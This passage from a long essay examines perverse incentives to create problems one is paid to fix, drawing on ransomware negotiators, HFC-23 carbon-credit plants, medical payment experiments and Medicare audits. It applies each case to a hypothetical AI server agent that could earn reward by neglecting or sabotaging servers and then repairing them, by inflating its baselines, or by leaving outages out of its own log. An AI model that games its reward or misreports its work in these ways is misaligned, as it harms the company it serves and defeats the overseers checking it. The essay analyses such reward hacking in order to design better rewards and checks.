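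According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the three men got access to the BlackCat group's ransomware in 2023 in return for 20% of any ransom. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each of them roughly $320,000 after that fee. Goldberg and Martin attacked five companies, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. Both pleaded guilty in December 2025, and a judge sentenced them to four years each in April 2026. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI followed him through ten countries.

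Goldberg and Martin made their money from the ransom, as any other attacker would. Their jobs in cybersecurity gave them useful skills, but in the Justice Department's account they did not profit by returning to repair the damage. They are therefore only loosely comparable to firefighters who set fires and gain from putting them out. Higher or lower fees for responding to attacks would probably not have changed what they did.

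Martino's other scheme is closer to problem creation, because he worsened the problems his employer's clients were paying to have solved. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* explains that BlackCat attackers paid him for confidential information about the clients' negotiating positions. This let the attackers push for the highest ransom each client would pay. The American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* reports that five of his clients paid a total of $75.25 million, including $25.66 million from one financial services company. It is unknown how much less they would have paid with an honest negotiator. In July 2026 a judge sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison, and by then the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets.

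A client would have had trouble noticing this. Companies under attack hire a negotiator because they don't know what a reasonable ransom is or how much the attackers will lower their demand. Attackers who refuse to go below the most the client can afford may look like hard bargainers. The client could review every message Martino sent on its behalf and approve of each one, because the harmful messages went through a different channel.

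Three convictions don't show how common such betrayals are among responders, but they affect honest responders too. Prosecutors said the men's conduct makes victims less willing to hire the experts they need. The £40 reward similarly made jurors suspicious of truthful witnesses.

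## Factories that made more waste gas to be paid for destroying it

Chemical plants that earned money by destroying a waste gas had to report how much of it they produced, unlike firefighters who set fires. Their reports make this the best-measured case of people physically creating a problem because they were paid to solve it.

### Why the gas was worth so much

The gas is hydrofluorocarbon-23 (HFC-23), a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. A plant can't avoid making some HFC-23, but its operators have some control over the waste rate, the amount of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. The rate is typically between 1.5% and 4%. Without regulation or payment, plants usually release the gas into the air, because an incinerator costs several million dollars and earns nothing.

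The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set up the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Under the CDM, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers in industrialised countries could use these credits to emit that much more. The Kyoto rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

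According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), destroying the gas cost plants less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. At a waste rate of 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 brought in 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits. Even at €10 per credit, these were worth €3,510, while destroying the gas cost less than €351. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) cites an estimate that the credits could be worth four to five times what it cost to make the HCFC-22. China taxed 65% of the revenue, but this still left a plant €3.50 from a €10 credit.

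As early as October 2004, Schneider, Graichen and Stricker told the scheme's board in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* that they were "highly concerned" about the consequences for the climate and the ozone layer, which HCFC-22 damages.

### Two caps and how plants responded to them

The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* (2010) describes two caps that the board adopted. Each year, a plant could earn credits only for waste gas from HCFC-22 production up to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate credits could not exceed 3%, or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years if that was lower. Only plants that had operated for at least three years of that period could join, so nobody could build a new plant to earn credits.

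If Q is a plant's output for the year, w its waste rate, and Q* and w* the two caps, it earned roughly

11,700 × min(Q, Q*) × min(w, w*)

credits. A plant gained nothing by exceeding either cap, but below the caps it earned more by making more waste. Suppose a plant has caps of 10,000 tonnes and 3%, and its engineers work out how to run it at 1.5%. Its credits would fall from 3.51 million a year to 1.755 million. At €10 per credit, the plant would lose about €17.6 million a year by preventing waste instead of destroying it.

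Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. The clearest evidence comes from two plants that reached their production cap before the end of a crediting year and could earn no more credits until the next one. Changshu Haike in China had waste rates between 1.64% and 1.87% before it joined the scheme. Carbon Market Watch reported that its rate stayed above its cap while it earned credits and fell well below it when it couldn't. Over five months in 2008 and 2009, the rate averaged 1.1%, although the plant was making a normal amount of HCFC-22. Quimobásicos in Mexico also lowered its waste rate when it could no longer earn credits. These comparisons are convincing because each plant is its own control, but they cover only two plants and short periods.

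The evidence from the other plants is less direct. Eleven of the 17 that had received credits ran at or just above their waste cap with little variation, although many plants' rates had varied a lot before the scheme. Another plant started below its cap but stayed above it in every later report. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted 12 plants that stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached their production cap. One in China made about 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the cap, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the new crediting year.

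The panel reported back in November 2010. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* accepts the allegations about specific plants but says not all plants behaved this way. Some may simply have scheduled their annual maintenance for after they reached the cap. The steady waste rates may also have arisen because the rules let a plant measure its waste several times and report the most favourable reading. A plant that did this would overstate its waste without producing more of it. The panel doubted that plants were making HCFC-22 mainly for the waste, since demand for the refrigerant was much larger than the capped output. However, it concluded that the rules could overstate how much gas plants would have released without the scheme, and recommended changing them.

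### The revised rules and the European ban

The board suspended the method in 2010, according to CDM Watch's *Note on the Proposed Methodology Revision for AM0001* (2011). A draft revision lowered the maximum creditable waste rate to either 1% or 1.4% and used average past output instead of the highest. CDM Watch (now Carbon Market Watch) asked for 0.2%. Every plant already made more waste than that, so none could have earned more by raising its rate. The group calculated that plants that already had incinerators could still profit from destroying the gas at a credit price of $1.

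The board eventually chose 1%, just below the lowest rate that Changshu Haike had reached without credits. This removed most of the incentive to keep the waste rate high, but plants could still earn 117 credits per tonne of HCFC-22, so they had a reason to produce up to their output cap.

The panel also considered a rate of 1.2% for plants that voluntarily destroyed gas from production lines outside the scheme. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* describes a new way to exploit this rule. A plant making 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on its eligible lines would earn 702,000 extra credits a year, but only if it destroyed at least the equivalent amount of gas from its other lines. If its only other line made 2,000 tonnes at a waste rate of 2%, that line's gas would be equivalent to 468,000 credits, and the plant could qualify by raising the line's waste rate to 3%. (The panel's note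 gives 2.5%, but its own figures require 3%.) The panel proposed a minimum size for the other lines to prevent this.

The revised rules had little effect. They applied to a plant only when it renewed its crediting period, and most plants never used them, according to *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024). The main market for HFC-23 credits also closed, because the European Commission banned their use after April 2013. European companies had used 46.4 million of the credits in 2009, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010).

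### What Russian plants did without the caps

Industrialised countries had a separate Kyoto scheme, Joint Implementation, in which the host country could approve projects and issue the credits itself. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that 97% of the scheme's credits were issued this way, without international oversight. A host country had to give up one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, which should have discouraged careless approvals, but Russia had plenty of spare allowances because its industry had collapsed after the fall of the Soviet Union.

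Two Russian sites, KCKK Polymer and HaloPolymer Perm, each made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. Waste SF₆ was even more valuable than HFC-23 because the Kyoto rules counted a tonne of it as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

According to Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, two of the sites' three projects calculated their credits in 2008 and 2009 using the CDM's safeguards. In June 2011 both switched to a method without those safeguards and applied it retroactively from 1 January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, their production of both waste gases rose to unprecedented levels and stayed high. The third project, which covered SF₆ at Perm, never had safeguards. Its owners developed it in 2011 and 2012 and claimed credits retroactively from the start of 2008. Its reported waste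 also rose far above historical levels.

Before the Perm plant could earn credits, its waste SF₆ equalled 2% of the useful SF₆ it made. That figure later reached 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that waste gas increased in every Russian project of this kind once extra waste could earn credits, mostly because of higher waste rates rather than higher production.

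The plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they received for periods without safeguards. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10, the excess credits would have been worth about €300 million, though the price later fell below €1.

The plants destroyed the extra gas, so it did little damage. The harm came from the credits they sold, which let buyers emit another 28 to 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in return for reductions that hadn't happened. An inspector who checked only whether the incinerators worked would have found nothing wrong.

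The timing is strong evidence that the plants responded to the incentive, but the records are poor. Kollmuss and colleagues found periods in which the first two projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made, and other periods in which they reported negative leaks, which are physically impossible. The auditor, Bureau Veritas Certification, flagged neither problem. Some of the recorded increase may therefore reflect false reporting rather than more gas. Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the criticism.

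### Did the scheme still reduce emissions overall?

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) argues that critics of the CDM counted the excess credits but not the HFC-23 that plants destroyed without credit. A plant that grew beyond its caps still burned nearly all its HFC-23 but earned credits for only part of it. In the paper's central estimate for twelve projects in China and Mexico, the two errors almost exactly cancel, because plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted even without the program and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit.

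This balance depends heavily on what the plants would have done without the scheme. The central estimate assumes their emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then levelled off, as an industry expert suggested. Under other assumptions, the scheme as it operated could have raised emissions by 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent or lowered them by 503 million. None of the scenarios uses the lower waste rates the two plants reached when their credits ran out, and using them would make the scheme look worse.

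Even if the central estimate is right, about 14% of the credits did not correspond to a reduction. Munnings and colleagues show that the scheme may have done no net harm to the climate, but plants could still have made extra waste gas for money. They also left out the Russian plants, which had no such caps. Probst and colleagues estimate that 68% of the HFC-23 credits and 16% of the SF₆ credits they examined represented real reductions. Their HFC-23 figure relies on the two CDM plants with credit-free periods and the Russian plants, so it may not represent the scheme as a whole.

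*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) argues that a better estimate of what plants would have emitted would not remove the perverse incentive. Suppose a company can build a plant that emits 100 units of gas, or 10 with an incinerator, or it can invest elsewhere and emit 5. The plant is the best investment only if it earns credits. The CDM's board would like the company to invest elsewhere and might announce that it won't issue any. But once the plant exists, it will emit 100 units without credits and 10 with them, so the board issues them. The company expects this and builds the plant. Emissions are 10 instead of 5, even though the board knew exactly what would have happened without the scheme.

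The CDM avoided the simplest version of this problem by excluding new plants, and it withheld credits for production above the caps. Calel's argument is more relevant to what happens when payments stop. Öko-Institut (2014) warned that plants might stop destroying the gas as credits lost their value, although destroying it cost existing projects less than €0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) reports that global emissions later rose, but the rise doesn't show that former CDM plants were responsible.

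Calel thought that if the board could not credibly refuse credits, funding the destruction directly might be better. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* similarly proposes paying plants their extra costs plus a reasonable return, instead of the market value of the credits. Plants would then profit much less from each additional tonne of waste.

### What a cap based on past output can do

A cap based on past output can limit how much anyone gains by creating a problem. Many CDM plants kept their creditable waste at the cap, which was never more than 3%, while waste SF₆ at Perm, which had no cap, reached 16.9%. But the cap doesn't show how much waste a plant needs to make now, since equipment improves and demand may fall. A plant that cuts its waste below its past level still earns less than one that stays at that level.

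A plant also has a reason to inflate its output while the regulator is setting the baseline. The HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, according to Munnings and colleagues, but the baseline included output from 2004. Suppose a plant that normally made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 made 11,000 in 2004. At a waste rate of 3%, it could earn up to 351,000 more credits a year for at least seven years, provided it kept making the extra 1,000 tonnes. At €10 per credit, that is about €3.5 million a year.

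Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period. This is weak evidence of manipulation because, as the CDM Executive Board noted, demand was growing and some plants had switched to HCFC-22 from other refrigerants. Munnings and colleagues' figures imply that the actual baselines allowed 9% to 14% more credits than baselines projected from 2002, before plants knew about the programme. Growth that the projections missed could explain some of that difference.

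The production cap was easier to manipulate than the waste cap because it used the highest year, so a plant could raise it with a single year of unusually high output. To raise the waste cap, which used the lowest year, a plant would have had to keep its waste rate high every year, including years before it had heard of the scheme. The average is a compromise, since inflating one year out of three raises it by a third of that year's increase.

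A regulator can avoid much of this by basing the baseline only on years before anyone knew they would count, but the baseline then becomes outdated sooner. Another option is a common standard, such as the 1% waste rate, that no plant can raise by inflating its own record. But the board had evidence for a rate that low partly because Changshu Haike had reached 1.1% when it had no credits to lose, and a plant that expects its best performance to become everyone's cap has a reason to hide it.

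A monthly cap on rewarded repairs would have the same weakness if the engineer set it at the number of repairs in the server agent's worst past month. The agent would benefit from one very bad month before she set the cap, and from reaching the cap every month afterwards.

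## Payment rules that reduced the incentive, and what they cost

Under a cap, an agent still gains from each extra problem until it reaches the limit. Other payment rules change how much it gains. In the server example, neglect followed by a repair scores higher than continued maintenance when γ(R − m) > m − b, where R, m and b are the scores for a repair, maintenance and neglect. The engineer could give all three the same score, credit repairs to a different agent, hold the agent responsible for the result, or increase the reward for keeping the site up. Governments and health insurers have tried versions of these rules on doctors and dentists, and economists have tested several in the laboratory.

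### Pay that does not depend on the amount of work

Under fee-for-service, a doctor earns a fee for each service she provides. A salary pays her for her time, and capitation pays her a fixed sum for each patient on her list, so neither pays her more for extra treatment. Under capitation she often bears the cost of treatment herself, which gives her a reason to provide too little.

Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, measured both tendencies in an experiment with 42 medical students. Each student chose between 0 and 10 services for each of 15 imaginary patients. Twenty students earned fees for their services, and 22 earned a fixed sum per patient. More services cost the student more, so those paid per patient would have earned most by providing none. The researchers converted the patients' benefits into money for real cataract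 operations, enough for nine people.

| Patient's health | Best number of services | Average under fee-for-service | Average under capitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 |

Students on capitation provided a third fewer services overall than students on fees. They gave the healthiest patients almost exactly the right amount and the sickest too little, while students on fees gave the healthiest about twice what they needed. The healthiest patients lost 15% of their possible benefit under fees and 7% under capitation. The sickest lost 6% under fees and 17% under capitation, though with so few students the difference for the sickest could be due to chance.

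Capitation worked as well as it did because the students cared about the patients. Only 8% of their choices maximised their own profit. An agent that cared only about its score would have provided nothing. Similarly, if the engineer gave every step the same score, the score would give the server agent no incentive to do any work.

Other experiments have found the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies. In *How medical insurance payment systems affect the physicians' provision behavior in China*, participants provided 12.88% more services under fee-for-service than under DIP, a Chinese system that pays by category of diagnosis and treatment. The average under DIP did not differ significantly from the best amount. The gap was again largest for patients in good health (24.49%) and smallest for those in bad health (5.68%).

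Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know the best amount of treatment. In *First do no harm*, Chalkley and Listl (2017) analysed 1.3 million treatment claims by Scottish dentists from 1998 to 2007. Dentists took significantly more X-rays when they earned fees than when they earned a salary, even after the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between dentists and between patients. The researchers accept that this could mean too many X-rays under fees or too few under salary, in a passage quoted in Dental Tribune's *Dentists with greater financial incentive take more radiographs*.

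The wider evidence on salaries is weak. Cochrane's *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, a 2021 review of 27 studies, found only low-certainty evidence that doctors paid per service provide more unnecessary services than salaried doctors. In the one randomised trial it cites for this, doctors paid per service saw more patients who were well. Some of those visits may have been unnecessary and others may have been useful check-ups, but the trial doesn't clearly separate the two.

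In theory, capitation encourages prevention, because a provider who prevents a problem avoids the cost of treating it. But the saving comes later, and the patient may have moved to another provider by then. If a filling would cost a dentist £60 and the patient has a 50% chance of staying, preventing the need for it is worth at most £30 to the dentist. *Adult capped dental payment model applied within a university setting* cites a review of a pilot capitation contract under which dentists provided fewer restorations, such as fillings, but also less preventive care.

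Fixed payments can also weaken the incentive to take on work. *Does capitation affect the delivery of oral healthcare and access to services?* describes a contract in Northern Ireland that paid a dental company £5.7 million a year to make reasonable efforts to register 57,000 patients and maintain their dental health. The company missed the registration target. The fixed payment gave it little reason to find the last few thousand patients, although recruiting 57,000 in areas with few dentists may simply have been difficult.

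### Adding a bonus for the right amount

A payer can try to correct both tendencies with a bonus for providing roughly the right amount of care. Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care*, tested this with 107 participants, 20 of them practising physicians, in sessions held between 2011 and 2013. Participants earned the bonus if the number of services they provided was within one of the best number.

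In the fee-for-service version, participants were paid 2 per service, and providing q services cost them q²/10. A mildly ill patient needed three services, but providing ten earned the highest profit, 20 − 10 = 10. Providing four earned only 8 − 1.6 = 6.4. A bonus of 5.6 for this patient raised the profit from four services to 12, making four the most profitable choice.

With the bonus, the average distance from the best number fell from 1.82 services to 0.63 under fees, and from 1.77 to 0.65 under capitation. Patients received about 90% of the possible benefit, up from 71%. Mildly ill patients gained most under fees, because participants had been overtreating them, while severely ill patients gained most under capitation.

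These are large improvements, but the payer had to know the right number of services to within one. The participants also couldn't make anyone ill, whereas the server agent can cause a fault, and a bonus for making the right repairs would still reward it for fixing that fault. The bonus does much more to prevent needless work than to prevent neglect or sabotage.

### Separating diagnosis from the sale

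Another approach is to have one person decide what the customer needs and another profit from selling it. If the agent that looks after the disk gets no credit for repairing an outage, its R is zero and it no longer gains from neglecting the disk. The context swapping described earlier similarly passed the benefit of an agent's behaviour to a competitor.

Drug prescribing is the main real-world test. In parts of Asia, doctors traditionally sold the drugs they prescribed. *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour* (Chou, Yip and colleagues, 2003) noted that several governments were interested in separating the two roles, but very few had done it, so there was little evidence on whether it worked.

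South Korea banned doctors from dispensing drugs in 2000. Before that, the national insurer paid doctors a set price for each drug, and they kept the difference between that price and what they had paid for it. A US government summary, *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, describes a study of 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 primary care clinics before and after the ban. Doctors prescribed fewer drugs afterwards, and fewer antibiotics for viral illnesses, which antibiotics don't treat. The drop in these antibiotic prescriptions suggests that doctors had written them partly for profit. But the ban was national, so other changes in the same period could have contributed.

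According to *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016), the share of patients with colds and similar infections who got antibiotics in primary care fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013. This longer record is harder to interpret because it starts two years after the ban, and the government also introduced reviews of antibiotic use and published data on prescribing. Antibiotic resistance did not fall significantly. Separation also meant that patients had to visit a pharmacy as well as a doctor, and the insurer had to pay pharmacists for dispensing.

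Taiwan's reform was easier to get around. It let clinics keep selling drugs if they employed a pharmacist on site, and many did. Others opened a pharmacy next door. Doctors who still had a stake in a pharmacy prescribed more than those who did not, and the policy did little to control drug spending.

The authorities also relied on doctors to voluntarily give patients prescriptions they could fill elsewhere. *Why Do Hospitals and Clinics in Taiwan Not Release Prescriptions?* found that doctors were generally less willing to do this when the total drug bill, at the insurer's prices, was higher. It concluded that doctors took their drug profits into account.

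*Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers sent test patients to doctors. Some of these patients said they would buy any drugs elsewhere, so the doctor had nothing to gain from prescribing an antibiotic. The researchers also tried to separate the effect of patients' own demand for antibiotics, and concluded that financial incentives were the main cause of overuse, at least among young, healthy patients like those in the study. This is better evidence about the incentive than a national reform can provide, because the researchers could change the incentive without changing the rest of the health system.

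A company could separate its server agents' roles fairly cheaply, but it would also need to separate their rewards. If one agent maintains the disks, another repairs outages, and training rewards both for the team's total approval, the first still benefits from neglecting the disks. A Taiwanese clinic with its own pharmacist has much the same problem. Separation may also slow repairs, because the agent that maintains a server probably knows most about it.

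### Liability, proof of service, reputation and competition

The market game in which language models played sellers was originally a test of which safeguards help human buyers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) ran it with 936 students and varied four conditions. Liability forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability let buyers confirm which treatment they had received, so sellers could not provide the basic treatment and charge for the thorough one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and competition let them choose among four sellers.

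The table shows the markets without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers obtained.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Big problems left unsolved | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

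Liability made the market worth entering for the average buyer, even though most sellers still overcharged. The average price rose from 7.08 to 7.77, but buyers' average earnings more than doubled, from 1.00 to 2.12. Buyers would have earned 1.6 by staying out of the market, which is more than they averaged without liability but less than they averaged with it.

In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well. The thorough treatment costs the seller 4 more than the basic one, so a seller who charges exactly 4 more for it earns the same profit either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Dulleck and colleagues predicted that sellers would charge 6 and 10, because buyers could trust those prices. But sellers chose equal-profit prices only about 4% of the time. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on the basic treatment and 2 on the thorough one. At those prices,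 sellers earned more by leaving a big problem unsolved, even though buyers could see which treatment they got.

If an agent earns the same for a repair as for a round of maintenance, after subtracting the cost of each, it no longer earns more by letting a fault develop. The experiment suggests that a market won't necessarily arrive at equal-profit prices by itself, so the engineer would have to set them. Equal profits also did not make every seller honest. In the few cases where sellers chose such prices under verifiability, they gave the thorough treatment for 40% of small problems, although it earned them nothing extra.

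In markets with no other safeguard, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. But sellers left about as many big problems unsolved, and efficiency did not rise significantly. Buyers who recognise a seller still can't tell whether an expensive treatment they received last time was necessary.

Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and increased trade, but it did not make sellers more honest. Without liability or verifiability, sellers in competitive markets left 73% of big problems unsolved. With liability, competition pushed prices so low that sellers earned 1.23 on average, less than if they had stayed out. Real sellers would presumably leave such a market or find another way to make money.

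Language models responded similarly to liability. When Erlei had models play both buyers and sellers, every buyer was willing to trade once sellers had to solve the problem. But sellers mostly charged close to 8 for the thorough treatment, when competition should have brought the price down to 5.

Liability can also introduce new errors when experts' costs differ. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) models a market in which the buyer doesn't know whether an expert's repair costs are high or low. With liability alone, some major problems go unrepaired. Adding verifiability leads experts to fix some minor problems with costly major treatments.

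In all these markets, buyers were randomly given a big or small problem, so no seller could cause one. The results show that liability can prevent inadequate repairs, but they don't show whether it stops sellers from creating problems. A liable agent would still earn R for solving a problem it had caused. The engineer would need something closer to a warranty, under which the agent earns nothing for repairing a fault that appears while it is responsible for the server. Neglect followed by repair would then earn 0, compared with 1.9 for maintenance.

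A warranty removes the reward for a repair just when the company needs the repair. In the laboratory, the software prevented liable sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. The engineer would instead have to penalise the agent for each step the site stays down, including after faults the agent could not have prevented.

### Paying for prevention and for fewer problems

The engineer could also leave the score for repairs at 5 and raise the score for maintenance from 1. At γ = 0.9, maintenance earns the higher total once its score exceeds 4.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.37.

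Paying directly for prevention increases it. Cochrane found that extra payments for meeting targets probably make children about 27% more likely to be up to date with their immunisations, and that higher fees for each immunisation have a similar effect, about 25%. In one trial, however, the improvement did not last after the payments ended. The effects on patients' health were less clear than those on the services doctors provided.

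Immunisation suits this kind of payment because a child needs a known number of doses. Disk cleaning has no such limit, so an agent that earns 2.4 for each round of maintenance again gains from needless work, in this case cleaning disks that are already clean.

To avoid this, the payer can reward the absence of problems and let the provider decide how to prevent them. Under shared savings, providers keep part of what they save, usually measured against a benchmark for expected spending. Suppose the engineer sets a quarterly benchmark for outages and gives the server agent 1 point for each outage below it. If the benchmark is fixed, each outage the agent prevents earns it a full point, and each one it causes loses it a point.

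However, a fixed benchmark becomes outdated, and updating it from the agent's own record weakens the incentive to prevent outages. If the benchmark is the previous quarter's number of outages, preventing one earns 1 point now but lowers the next benchmark by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the agent gains only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points.

Using the highest of the previous three quarters as the benchmark is worse. In a quarter that sets a new high, the agent loses 1 point now for an extra outage, but the outage can raise the next three benchmarks, which gains the agent 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 points. The agent then gains by causing outages, much as the factories could gain from a single year of unusually high output.

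A rule that pays for fewer problems also rewards providers for avoiding difficult cases. *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* (Wagenschieber and Blunck, 2024) combined 34 earlier reviews covering 971 studies. Bundled payments, a set amount per patient or episode of illness, reduced the volume of treatment in some studies, but some providers also became more selective about whom they treated. Some reviews of payment for performance also found that providers selected patients and neglected care that earned no bonus, while others found no change in selection. If the server agent could choose its machines, it could similarly take the new ones and leave the old ones to someone else.

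Wagenschieber and Blunck concluded that fee-for-service and payment tied to quality had the most positive effects on patient care. But they counted an increase in the use of health care as an improvement, so needless treatment encouraged by fee-for-service also counts in its favour.

Their findings on global payment, in which a fixed amount covers a broad range of care, were mixed. Some studies found that patients used more care, and others found that they used less or the same amount. A budget's effects depend heavily on its details. *Global Budgets and Provider Incentives*, by Chou, Deily and colleagues, describes a system that Taiwan introduced in 2002, in which hospitals shared a fixed budget. The insurer first paid for their drugs at full price, then paid for other services from what was left, often at a discount.

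If twenty equal hospitals share such a budget, a hospital that prescribes an extra $100 of drugs collects the full $100. This leaves $100 less for other services, but the hospital bears only about $5 of that loss. The budget limits total spending but still rewards each hospital for prescribing more. A company would create a similar incentive if it divided a fixed pool of approval among twenty server agents according to their repairs.

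The effect of rewarding an agent for the absence of problems also depends on who counts the problems. If the engineer relies on the agent's own log, the agent gets the same reward for omitting an outage from the log as for preventing it.

| Rule | Measured effect | Side effect or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capitation instead of fees | A third fewer services in the experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues | Sicker patients received too little care |
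| Bonus for nearly the right amount | Distance from the best amount fell by about 65% in the experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues | The payer must know the right amount |
| Separating prescribing from selling | Less prescribing after South Korea's ban | Extra dispensing costs; in Taiwan, clinics kept pharmacies on site |
| Liability | Efficiency rose from 18% to 84% in the markets of Dulleck and colleagues | Higher prices and 75% overcharging |
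| Verifiability | Overcharging became impossible | Sellers left 60% of big problems unsolved |
| Reputation | Overcharging fell from 88% to 62% with no other safeguard | No significant gain in efficiency |
| Competition | Prices fell by about 2 points | Sellers still left most big problems unsolved without liability |
| Extra pay for immunisation | About 25% to 27% higher immunisation rates, according to Cochrane | The gain faded in one trial when payment ended |
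| Bundled or global payment | Mixed effects on the use of care, according to Wagenschieber and Blunck | Some providers selected easier patients |

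## Monitoring that caught or deterred created problems

Besides changing the reward for a repair, a company can check the work. The engineer might check whether a repair was needed by asking if the disk was really full and if the server had to be restarted. This exposes false alarms and unnecessary work. But if the agent let the disk fill or installed a faulty setting, the outage is real and the repair is necessary. To catch that, she has to check the origin of the fault, for example by asking why the disk filled up.

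Most of the good evidence is about checking the need, because health insurers do it on a very large scale.

### Auditing hospital stays

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, however long they last. This made stays of up to two days very profitable, and officials suspected that many were unnecessary. In 2011 Medicare told four private auditing firms to find the unnecessary ones and reclaim the money. A computer program flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually read the patient's records.

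In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) estimated that each dollar spent on these audits saved Medicare $24 to $29. The auditors picked the claims most likely to contain errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would have been misleading. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals across the border between two audit firms' territories, where one firm happened to audit more than the other. When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, admissions fell by about 2%. Between 72% and 89% of the savings came from stays that no longer took place, and the rest from money the auditors recovered.

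The size of this deterrent effect is a little surprising, because a hospital that failed an audit usually only had to repay the money. But it still lost what it had spent treating the patient. Many of the unnecessary admissions were also probably mistakes, since they took about two years to fall fully and stayed low after the audits slowed down. Hospitals also bought software to check whether a stay met the insurer's rules, which they would have had little reason to do if they had already known which patients to send home.

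The server agent has no treatment costs to lose. Maintenance earns it 1 point and a false repair earns it 5. If the engineer only takes back those 5 points when she catches a false repair, she has to catch more than 80% of them for maintenance to earn more on average.

The audits also cost honest hospitals money, since 57% of the manual reviews in 2011 found no error. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 Medicare saved, about five times what Medicare paid the auditors. Most of this was a one-off upfront cost, probably for things like software and training.

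To find out whether patients were harmed, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred auditors from questioning any stay that lasted past two midnights. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who came just before, so admitting them carried a higher risk of an audit. Florida hospitals began admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. For moderately ill patients, the chance of admission fell by up to 25%. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, but the records did not include deaths.

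The auditors also had a bad incentive, because they kept 9% to 12.5% of whatever they reclaimed. They couldn't create an unnecessary stay, but they could report a false problem by calling a necessary stay unnecessary. They lost the fee if the hospital won on appeal, which limited the temptation. Hospitals still complained, and in 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the money to those that dropped their appeals. A company that rewards a second AI model for each fault it finds in the server agent's work should expect similar disputes.

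### Proof before payment

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, and most patients need it three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't travel safely any other way. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare spent $7.7 billion on scheduled rides between 2003 and 2017, many of them for patients who did not qualify. Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride.

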